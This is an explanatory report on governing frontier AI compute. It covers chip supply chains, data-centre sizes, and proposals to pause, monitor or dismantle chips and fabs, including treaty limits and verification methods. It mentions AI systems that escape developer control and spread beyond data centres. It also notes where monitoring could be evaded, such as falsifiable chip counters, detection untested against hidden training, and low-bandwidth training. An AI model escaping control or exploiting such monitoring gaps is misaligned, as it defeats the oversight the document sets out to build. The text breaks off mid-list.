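# Pausing or dismantling frontier AI compute: data centres, advanced chips and chip factories as points of control

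## AI chips, data centres and the factories that make the chips

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, depends on very large numbers of specialised processors called AI chips. A few companies design these chips, and one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of them. Most of the chips run in data centres, the largest of which need as much electricity as a city. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop the development of more capable AI by controlling this hardware, known as compute. Governments could switch off the chips, inspect them or close the factories that make them.

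In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) name four dangers that a halt would address: AI systems that pursue unintended goals and disempower or kill humanity, misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, a war triggered by an AI arms race, and an extreme concentration of power. They focus on chips because frontier progress has needed so many of them, and because a government can count machines and switch them off, unlike ideas or software.

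### Training and inference

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. To train one, a developer starts with weights that are close to random, then repeats a cycle a huge number of times: run examples through the model, measure how far the output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference means using the finished model to get answers or actions, and it doesn't change the weights.

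The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run has a total in FLOP, and a chip has a speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format now common in AI. Suppose that a company keeps 100,000 H100s busy for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at a third of their peak speed. The run comes to

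100,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 3) × 7.8 million ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

One H100 working alone at the same rate would need about 25,000 years.

Those assumptions are close to practice. As of August 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips running for months, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a 2025 book that argues for a halt. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, on only 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which cost about $10,000 each, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to the supply chain by the campaign group PauseAI.

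The chips in a training run have to exchange results continually, because each round of training starts from the weights that the previous round produced. They cannot work separately for months and pool their results at the end, and a slow connection between them leaves expensive processors idle. This is the main reason developers put so many chips side by side, with very fast links between them, and why a training run occupies all of them at once.

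Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. The chips need only enough memory to hold the weights, plus some working space. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the largest open models, whose weights anyone can download, at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen would hold the weights and two standard eight-chip servers would run the model. AI companies still use enormous numbers of chips for inference, because they run many copies of a model at once for their customers, but somebody who has the weights and a small cluster can run one copy. Barnett compares the 10,000 or 100,000 chips needed to train a frontier model with the few needed to run it, and concludes that governments would find it much easier to restrain training than inference.

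### How AI chips differ from consumer processors

The central processor in a laptop or phone has a few fast, versatile cores that handle many kinds of task. Training and inference consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so an AI chip devotes most of its area to thousands of simple units that do this arithmetic in parallel. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that AI chips are typically tens to thousands of times faster than consumer central processors at AI work, depending on the chip and the task. They also use far more power. A phone's processor uses a few watts. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

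AI chips such as Nvidia's were developed from graphics processors, which also do a great deal of arithmetic in parallel, and gaming cards still overlap with them in speed. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card released the same year as the H100, reaches about a third of the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. It went on sale at $1,599, when an H100 cost around $30,000, so it offers more raw arithmetic per dollar. But it has only 24 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor so that data reaches it about three times as fast. The H100 also has dedicated links to neighbouring chips, while the gaming card has to send its data through the much slower slot that connects it to the PC. These differences matter little for running a small model at home, but a great deal for making tens of thousands of processors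 work together.

AI computation has become cheaper even as the chips have become more expensive. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI calculates that the 2022 chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a set of design files. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, and designers such as Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Nvidia, in California, dominates this step. Epoch AI attributes to Nvidia about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025, and more than 66% of their computing capacity. Google came second with its TPU chips, which it develops with the American company Broadcom. Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei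 had smaller shares, and Huawei accounted for about 6% of the chips in 2025. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls cut it off from the factories that the others use.

Companies that design chips but don't make them send their design files to a fab, or chip factory. The fab starts with wafers, discs of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across, bought from companies such as Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan and Siltronic in Germany. It coats each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, projects a circuit pattern onto it and etches the pattern into the surface. The photoresist comes mainly from Japanese firms. The fab repeats this process for dozens of layers over several months.

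Printing the finest layers of an advanced chip requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. This is the narrowest point in the supply chain, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV lithography machines. If Anyone Builds It describes each machine as the size of a school bus, weighing around 200 tons and costing hundreds of millions of dollars. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for the mirrors that steer the light. PauseAI thinks it likely that no other company could make these mirrors, and notes that ASML bought a 25% stake in its supplier in 2016.

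The fab almost always belongs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. TSMC has 72.5% of the contract manufacturing market for all kinds of chips, from car chips to phone processors, according to an estimate by the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to the same data in 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. TSMC's share is larger for advanced chips. It makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI says that nearly all AI chips pass through the company. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan. Its first Arizona plant is now producing chips, and it plans five more there as part of a $165 billion investment.

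An AI chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made separately from its processor. It consists of several layers of DRAM, the working memory found in phones and PCs, stacked vertically. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip and uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. Three companies supply nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their respective shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50%, 33% and 18%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, October 2026).

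Advanced packaging joins the processor and the HBM into a single unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and CNAS finds that nearly every major AI chip uses its CoWoS process. A packaging shortage can limit the output of finished chips. CNAS notes that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because CoWoS capacity was limited.

Server makers then mount the finished chips on boards, usually several to a server, and add ordinary processors, storage, networking and cooling. The servers go into racks in a data centre, which needs its own power supply and cooling plant. All this equipment also uses electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the AI chips inside it.

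No company along this chain can expand quickly. A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and TSMC's customers have booked its newest production lines through 2028. In May 2026 CNAS judged that chip production had replaced electricity as the tightest limit on AI compute and would hold back its growth for at least another year. A government that wanted to restrict new chips would therefore be dealing with an industry that already runs at full capacity and has few sites. Some of its production lines also make chips for phones and PCs.

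### How many AI chips exist, and who has them

Analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents because an old chip and a new one may differ several-fold in computing power. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can be quite different from peak speed, because it also depends on memory, software and the connections between chips.

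Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were running, assuming installation takes three months. The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, by coincidence, because older, slower chips offset newer, faster ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so most of the world's AI compute is only a year or two old. The stock has grown a good deal since the end of 2025, and a similar pace through 2026 would bring it to around 50 million H100-equivalents by December. Google's TPUs alone added about 2 million in the third quarter.

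Five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned more than 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google owned the most, around 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting chips smuggled past American export controls.

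Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The 10% refers to where chips went and the 5% to which companies own them, so the two need not match. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute there, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

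The companies best known for frontier AI own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and that Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Google and Meta train frontier models too, but they also use AI chips to choose advertisements, rank posts and answer search queries, and cloud companies rent chips to many kinds of customers. A general shutdown of AI chips would stop these other uses as well as frontier training.

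### The largest sites

The biggest data centres have grown even faster than the total stock. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed three American sites as the largest by electrical capacity in November 2026. New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee could supply 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, could supply 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The figures for the data centres show how much power each site can draw, which may be more than it uses on a given day. Epoch AI estimates them from satellite images,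 permits, company statements and visible cooling equipment, and about four in five of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The gap between New Carlisle and Colossus 2 is well within that margin, and Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity.

Larger sites are on the way, such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Huawei's much smaller data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

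Even a gigawatt site holds only a small part of the world's AI compute. AI data centres had a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, so the three largest sites of November 2026 would make up perhaps a tenth of that total, and a smaller share of today's. If governments closed only the most conspicuous sites, most AI chips would keep running.

### Where governments could act

A government could intervene at three points: existing chips, the data centres that house them, and the production of new chips. The first two overlap because AI chips are of little use for frontier training without a building that can power, cool and connect them. A government could ban new data centres, cut the power to existing ones or limit their size without knowing where every chip is. To be sure that nobody is training in secret, it would have to account for the chips themselves, which, unlike buildings,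 can be moved. Production is the most concentrated of the three, and Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, but halting production would not affect the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already in use.

A government could pause, monitor or dismantle data centres and chip factories. A pause stops the activity but leaves the equipment in place. Chips are disconnected from power, or a chip factory stops production, and inspectors from other countries confirm that nothing is running. The owners cannot use their hardware during the pause, but they could restart soon after it ended.

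Monitoring allows the hardware to keep running within limits. Inspectors or devices check that a data centre is running approved models and not training a forbidden one, or that a fab is making only the chips it has declared. This would preserve most of AI's economic value, but it depends on checks that rival states trust. Barnett treats switching off the chips as the last resort for governments without such checks, because it would also end the benefits of models people already use.

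Dismantling means destroying or removing the equipment, so that a change of policy could not quickly undo the halt. The length of the halt would depend on how much of the industry was dismantled. If ASML, Zeiss and the memory makers were still in business, a replacement chip factory would take the usual two to four years. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to reproduce the whole supply chain.

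## The case for shutting down AI chips and the factories that make them

In an April 2026 blog post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, argued that governments should dismantle most of the industry that supplies AI compute. They would close the factories that make the most advanced chips, along with key suppliers such as ASML, Zeiss and the quartz mines of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. They would also remove AI chips from data centres. Governments would compensate the companies through buyouts and pay anyone who handed in a chip missing from the official count, perhaps well above the market price. They might also monitor the industry's former workers to stop it from restarting in secret.

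Krueger accepts these costs because, as he told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, he thinks superintelligent AI (systems much smarter than people across the board) is about five years away and nobody knows how to control it. According to the transcript, openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, he also said that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He allowed that there might be cheaper ways to stop the development of superintelligence, but he preferred an outright end to chip production because he thought it would be more robust, and could start sooner, than a complicated system for checking how people use chips.

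Krueger gives no figure for the compensation. At the H100's price of about $30,000, buying the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost $600 billion, before any premium and without the factories. Newer chips cost less for the same computing power, but the stock has more than doubled since then. The buyback may also miss hidden chips. A state that hides chips on purpose wouldn't sell at any price, and other holders may expect a better offer from a secret buyer than from the government, because the remaining chips become scarcer once production stops.

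### Why remove the hardware?

Krueger attributes AI's progress to trillions of dollars of investment in hardware, so he expects progress to stop if that hardware is removed. Recent trends partly support him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review, calculates that at current growth rates the largest training runs of 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. That growth could not continue for long without new chips.

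Closing the factories would not be enough to stop frontier training, which could continue for a while if AI companies took over chips that now do other work. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used less than a quarter of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, so they could have quadrupled theirs without any new chips.

Developers also make progress by finding better methods. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so removing the hardware would slow this progress too, though by an unknown amount. If a few hundred chips became enough to train a dangerous model, dismantling the industry would no longer prevent someone from training one.

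The plan also depends on AI hardware being scarce and hard to hide. Krueger writes that there is really only one factory for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind and China's SMIC further back. But TSMC is a company with many factories. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Samsung alongside TSMC as a maker of AI chips, and Barnett and colleagues count dozens of highly advanced chip factories. Krueger places the main parts of the supply chain in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, but leaves out South Korea, which supplies high-bandwidth memory, and Japan, which supplies photoresist.

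These corrections mean that more governments would have to agree, but nearly all of those governments are friendly to the United States. A small coalition could still stop most of the world's production. The main exception is Huawei's separate supply chain, which only China could shut down.

Existing chips are a harder problem than factories. Krueger expects data centres to be detectable by the power and cooling they need, and in a November 2026 article for Fortune, *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, he wrote that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. If he is right, up to 50,000 of today's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents could still be missed, which is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. To train a large model, their owners would have to bring the chips together or link them over long distances.

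Krueger argues that removing AI chips and the factories that make them would let governments avoid two bad options. He wrote his post after watching *The AI Doc*, a documentary that in his view made governments choose between letting anyone build powerful AI, at the risk of terrorists using it to kill billions of people, and spying on everyone to prevent this. He thinks they can avoid both while dangerous AI still needs an industrial quantity of rare machines, because they only have to police the industry. If they wait, he fears they will either drift into mass surveillance as AI gets cheaper or panic after a disaster and bomb data centres.

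The amount of surveillance the plan avoids depends on how many people work in the industry. Chip design companies alone employ tens of thousands, and a programme to watch everyone with the relevant skills would also have to cover staff at fabs, memory makers and equipment suppliers. These are far fewer people than mass surveillance would reach, but still a large number to watch for decades.

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by a specialist who helped advise the US government on chip export controls, raises a broader objection. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and the adviser spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses before concluding that there probably wasn't one. The adviser argues that governments could not control chips that tightly without intruding on everyone's privacy and freedom. This objection is stronger against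 plans that keep the chips running than against Krueger's, because inspectors don't need to tell good uses from bad if every chip is off. But a full shutdown also ends the good uses, and inspectors still have to search for hidden chips.

Krueger also argues that delay makes removal harder. Barnett examines this in more detail by rating how easily governments could undo various developments. He considers the spread of chips and chip-making difficult to reverse. He considers better training methods and the creation of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. He finds no clear sign by which governments could know they were about to run out of time, so he advises them to act early.

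The number of chips has grown fast, but ASML and TSMC still dominate chip-making. Waiting could make chips easier to locate, because manufacturers could build location tracking into the next generation, as Barnett recommends. The need to act quickly comes mostly from the growing number of chips and the falling cost of training.

### What a halt would require

Krueger's post contains little practical detail. Barnett and colleagues had already supplied much of it in their July 2025 paper on the technical requirements for a halt. They sort the measures into six groups: locating chips, controlling chip manufacturing, monitoring the use of compute, overseeing AI developers, keeping models and methods from spreading, and restricting research. They also ask whether each measure would help restrict training, later changes to trained models, or inference. If a dangerous model already exists, for instance,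 it is too late to limit training, and governments have to control inference.

They rate the technology for each measure as well. A high rating means that no technical obstacle remains, a medium rating that governments would need significant work to put the measure into practice, and a low rating that it lacks even a working prototype. The ratings are preliminary. They include the following:

| Readiness | Measures |
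|---|---|
| High | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; watching for new fabs; confirming that a fab has shut down |
| Medium | Moving chips into declared data centres; controlling chip-making equipment and materials; inspecting working fabs; developing inference-only chips |
| Low | Tracking chips through their own hardware; enforcing limits through hardware or software on the chip; monitoring consumer computers |

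A physical shutdown could rely mostly on highly rated measures, which is an advantage over plans that let the chips run under supervision. But the ratings cover only technology, and a government may refuse to let inspectors in no matter how well their instruments work.

Barnett and colleagues' proposal for a chip production moratorium comes closest to Krueger's. Governments would stop making new AI chips worldwide, on the theory that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. Each state would only have to confirm that its rivals were making no cutting-edge chips, which is much easier than finding out what a chip is computing. One state might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort. Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without any controls on existing chips or research.

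That estimate now looks optimistic. The world's AI compute has probably more than tripled since July 2025, which weakens the theory that the dangerous hardware has yet to be built. Barnett himself wrote in 2026 that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Barnett and colleagues compare the moratorium with four other plans, one of which is their own. In that plan, Last-minute Wake-up, governments act only after AI has caused substantial harm, first dealing with the emergency and then imposing worldwide monitoring of compute. Among the other three, *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes licensing AI development based on the compute involved and preventing superintelligence for two decades. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes enforcing compute limits through the chips' own hardware and increasing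 developers' legal liability for the riskiest systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on deterrence, with states threatening to sabotage one another's most destabilising AI projects.

All five plans need substantial control over compute. Most also need to keep powerful models from spreading, and most rely on technology with a low readiness rating. Barnett and colleagues conclude that governments should develop these tools and begin tracking chips internationally before the need arises.

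In an appendix, Barnett and colleagues consider emergencies, such as an AI system that has escaped its developers' control or a criminal's use of AI for a large cyberattack. Investigators would have to find the machines running the system, perhaps from its internet addresses. Cloud companies and online banks could slow its spread by checking that their customers are human, and stock markets and power grids would need circuit breakers to keep one failure from causing others. Shutting down a system confined to data centres would be fairly straightforward, but they doubt that anyone would know how to stop one that had spread to personal computers. They suggest research into desperate measures such as shutting off parts of the electrical grid or disabling electronics with wide-area electromagnetic pulses. Dismantling data centres could prevent such an emergency, but would do little about copies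 that had already left them.

### From closing the fabs to destroying the chips

A planned shutdown would begin with production, since each month adds chips that governments later have to find. *AI breakout time*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that governments could lock down the whole supply chain at once by halting or closely supervising ASML. This would keep the industry from expanding, but fabs could still make chips with the EUV machines they already own unless ASML disabled those too. According to PauseAI, the machines have remote kill-switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. If the switches work, production of the most advanced chips could stop within days. Governments would also have to close the packaging lines to keep manufacturers from finishing the processors already in stock.

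Owners could restart an intact chip factory far sooner than they could build a new one, but the workforce might be harder to restore than the building. Krueger points out that no single employee knows how to make TSMC's chips, because the knowledge is spread across the company. If a long closure scattered the staff among other jobs, even a perfectly preserved factory might produce mostly defective chips until a new team had learned the process.

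The next step is to cut the power to existing chips. Operators could do this in hours or days, and could switch the chips back on just as quickly. The US government could reach most of the world's AI compute with a few orders, because American companies own it. Businesses that depend on the chips would want more time to move their services to ordinary processors.

Inspectors from rival states would then confirm that nothing was running. At a declared data centre they could check the racks, measure the incoming power and leave cameras behind, while satellites monitored the site for heat. The visits might take only weeks, but governments could spend much longer negotiating access, especially to military sites. Inspection would warn other states of a restart but would not slow it. The warning would be short, because a government that expelled the inspectors could have its chips running again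 within days.

Moving the chips into guarded stores would give a longer warning of a restart. Epoch AI allows about three months for installing new chips, and a government that seized stored ones would probably need about as long to reinstall them. Removing millions of chips would also take months. Storage would leave a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended.

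Once workers had removed the chips, crushing or shredding them would be quick and irreversible. The time gained would depend on whether the factories could still make more. The industry added roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so working factories could replace the entire stock of 50 million in less than two years. If governments destroyed the factories as well, the owners would need several years to rebuild them before they could replace any chips, and far longer if the equipment suppliers were gone too.

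Each step towards destruction makes cheating slower and a mistaken shutdown more expensive. Barnett and colleagues want a halt that governments can reverse once they are sure that AI is safe. Krueger puts more weight on preventing a restart, but he hasn't said exactly how far he would go. In an article for Common Dreams he called for governments to "get rid of the compute" as part of an indefinite global pause, which could mean either storing the chips or destroying them. According to openparliament.ca, he told the Canadian committee that he wanted "some breathing room". Governments could provide that without destroying anything.

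### Would TSMC have to close?

One reader of Krueger's post asked whether he was proposing to shut down TSMC entirely, since he seemed to expect phones and laptops to stay in production. The post implies a partial closure, because Krueger would end much but not all of the leading hardware companies' work. He says that if AI hardware went back a decade, consumers would lose little apart from AI itself, because phones and laptops have barely improved in that time. TSMC made phone processors a decade ago without EUV machines. On this reading, the company would lose its most advanced fabs and keep its older ones.

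Closing the advanced fabs would still stop many chips that have nothing to do with AI. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video generation, reports that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production in 2025, but about 90% of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Governments could therefore halt most AI chip production by closing the packaging lines and HBM plants while leaving the advanced fabs open. Chip designers could respond by pairing their processors with ordinary graphics memory, as gaming cards do, but those chips would be much less suitable for frontier training.

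*If Anyone Builds It* suggests letting fabs keep running under monitoring, provided that they make no specialised AI chips. This would hurt consumers less than closing the fabs, but it would be harder to check. Satellite images can help to show that a fab has shut down, but someone has to go inside a working fab to examine what it makes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, would let production continue at fabs that inspectors can track and halt it at the others. In the worst case, all production would stop.

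By November 2026 Krueger was proposing to end the production of chips that can train AI and have the industry make inference-only chips instead, a plan he described in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. He was no longer proposing to close the leading chip factories.

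## The case for banning large training runs and monitoring the chips

Governments could also leave most AI chips running and restrict what people do with them. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, published a draft treaty of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the training of more powerful models, while people could keep using existing ones. The halt would last until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades.

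Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling the chips and the supply chain, which Krueger proposed. They accept that a country that broke the agreement could move much faster if its chips were still in place, but they think inspectors can keep track of the chips, and they want to keep the benefits of existing AI.

### The limits on training and on chips

Under the draft, anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would first have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical staff could examine the model during training and pause the run if its abilities worried them. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, with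 possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so governments can't stop people from running them. But greatly improving an old model takes a lot of compute, which governments can restrict.

The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server with 72 newer processors, would exceed the limit.

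The limits on chips and on training fit together, as a short calculation shows. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run might use 40% of that. Sixteen of them therefore deliver

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that rate they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the H100's speed, and 50% utilisation.

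The owner of an unmonitored cluster could easily do a training run large enough to need approval without getting it, and only the law would deter them. Reaching the banned level on one such cluster would take years, and the run might be detected. Finishing in 90 days would take between 130 and 320 H100s, depending on the assumptions. That is only eight to twenty clusters of the permitted size, so the draft also forbids linking them. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second or work together on the same task.

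A lower chip limit would make cheating harder, but governments would also struggle to enforce it. Scher and colleagues think finding 10,000 chips in one place is fairly easy, 1,000 is uncertain, and fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. By their account, the limit of 16 is already hard to enforce.

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues set their limit cautiously, at 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than developers used for some of the better open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴), and hundreds of times less than a run on 100,000 H100s would use. They wanted a margin because training methods will improve, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a more capable model each year. They point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the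 United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

### Bringing the chips under supervision

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and bring them into declared sites, a process called consolidation. The biggest data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Countries would submit a register of the chips in each cluster, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

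Finding the large data centres might take only days or weeks, but moving the smaller clusters to declared sites could take longer, because those sites may not have enough room. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could instead start with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and work down. That would suit the inspectors, but it would give a dishonest state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

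The coalition would track new chips from the factory through testing, packaging and sale until they reached a declared site, and would monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap yearly production to stop any member from building up a large stock and then leaving the agreement. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips or chip-making equipment.

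The draft also restricts research on more efficient training and chips, and on ways to train a model across scattered sites, to slow the progress that comes from better methods.

### What inspectors could check today

Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors must make sure nobody uses them for a forbidden training run. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rates 20 methods of controlling AI hardware as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings are based on Ansari's own reading of the published literature, and secret work may be further along.

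Physical inspection can be used now, though it takes a lot of staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already relies on it at nuclear sites, where it also has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A camera can show that nobody has moved or rewired the chips, but not what the chips are computing.

Measurements of power and network traffic reveal more, because a large training run draws a lot of power for weeks and its chips exchange far more data than chips that serve customers. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for rough detection, but it can't tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published figures on false alarms. Software that combined power, network and processor data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody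 has systematically tested the software against operators who are.

Inspectors could also make training harder by replacing the fast cables between chips with slow ones. With the methods of 2025, a model could still serve users over the slow cables. Ansari rates such cabling limits as near-term. The limits are becoming less useful, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

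Rerunning parts of the training would provide more direct evidence. The operator declares each job and saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data. Inspectors pick a stretch between two copies, repeat that part of the training on machines they trust and check that they get the same result. Researchers have published methods for doing this, but Ansari finds that none is yet provably secure or practical for frontier training. A rerun also can't reveal work that the operator never declared. To detect that, inspectors would need to compare the total amount of computation each chip had done with the declared jobs.

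The H100 has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. A meter that an owner couldn't falsify exists only as a design.

Location checks are closer to use. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down its position. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies. These checks would help inspectors notice that a chip had left its declared site, but would not show what the chip was being used for.

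### Licences and off-switches

Governments could also make chips stop working unless their permission to run is regularly renewed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) builds much of its plan, the Compute Pause Button, on this idea. The plan combines controls inside the chips with a global chip registry, identity checks on cloud customers, export controls and limits on production.

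Under one of their proposals, each chip would have a licence for a fixed amount of computation. After using up that amount, the chip would shut down or slow down drastically until the owner obtained a new licence from a regulator or treaty body. The owner could load the licence from a disk, so the chip would not need an internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add a basic version to existing AI chips within a year through a software update, but rate its resistance to tampering as low.

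A limit on each chip would not be enough, because a developer could split a large run among many chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a possible solution that relies on a secure processor beside each chip, though no such processor is available yet. The processor would attach a receipt to the chip's results recording how much computation went into them, and the next chip would add its own share. The total for the finished model would include the computation done by every chip that had worked on it.

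An off-switch inside the chip would be harder to defeat. Petrie (2025) describes one in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. A manufacturer would scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each in control of some operation the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data. It would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every circuit has an allowance of zero and blocks its operation.
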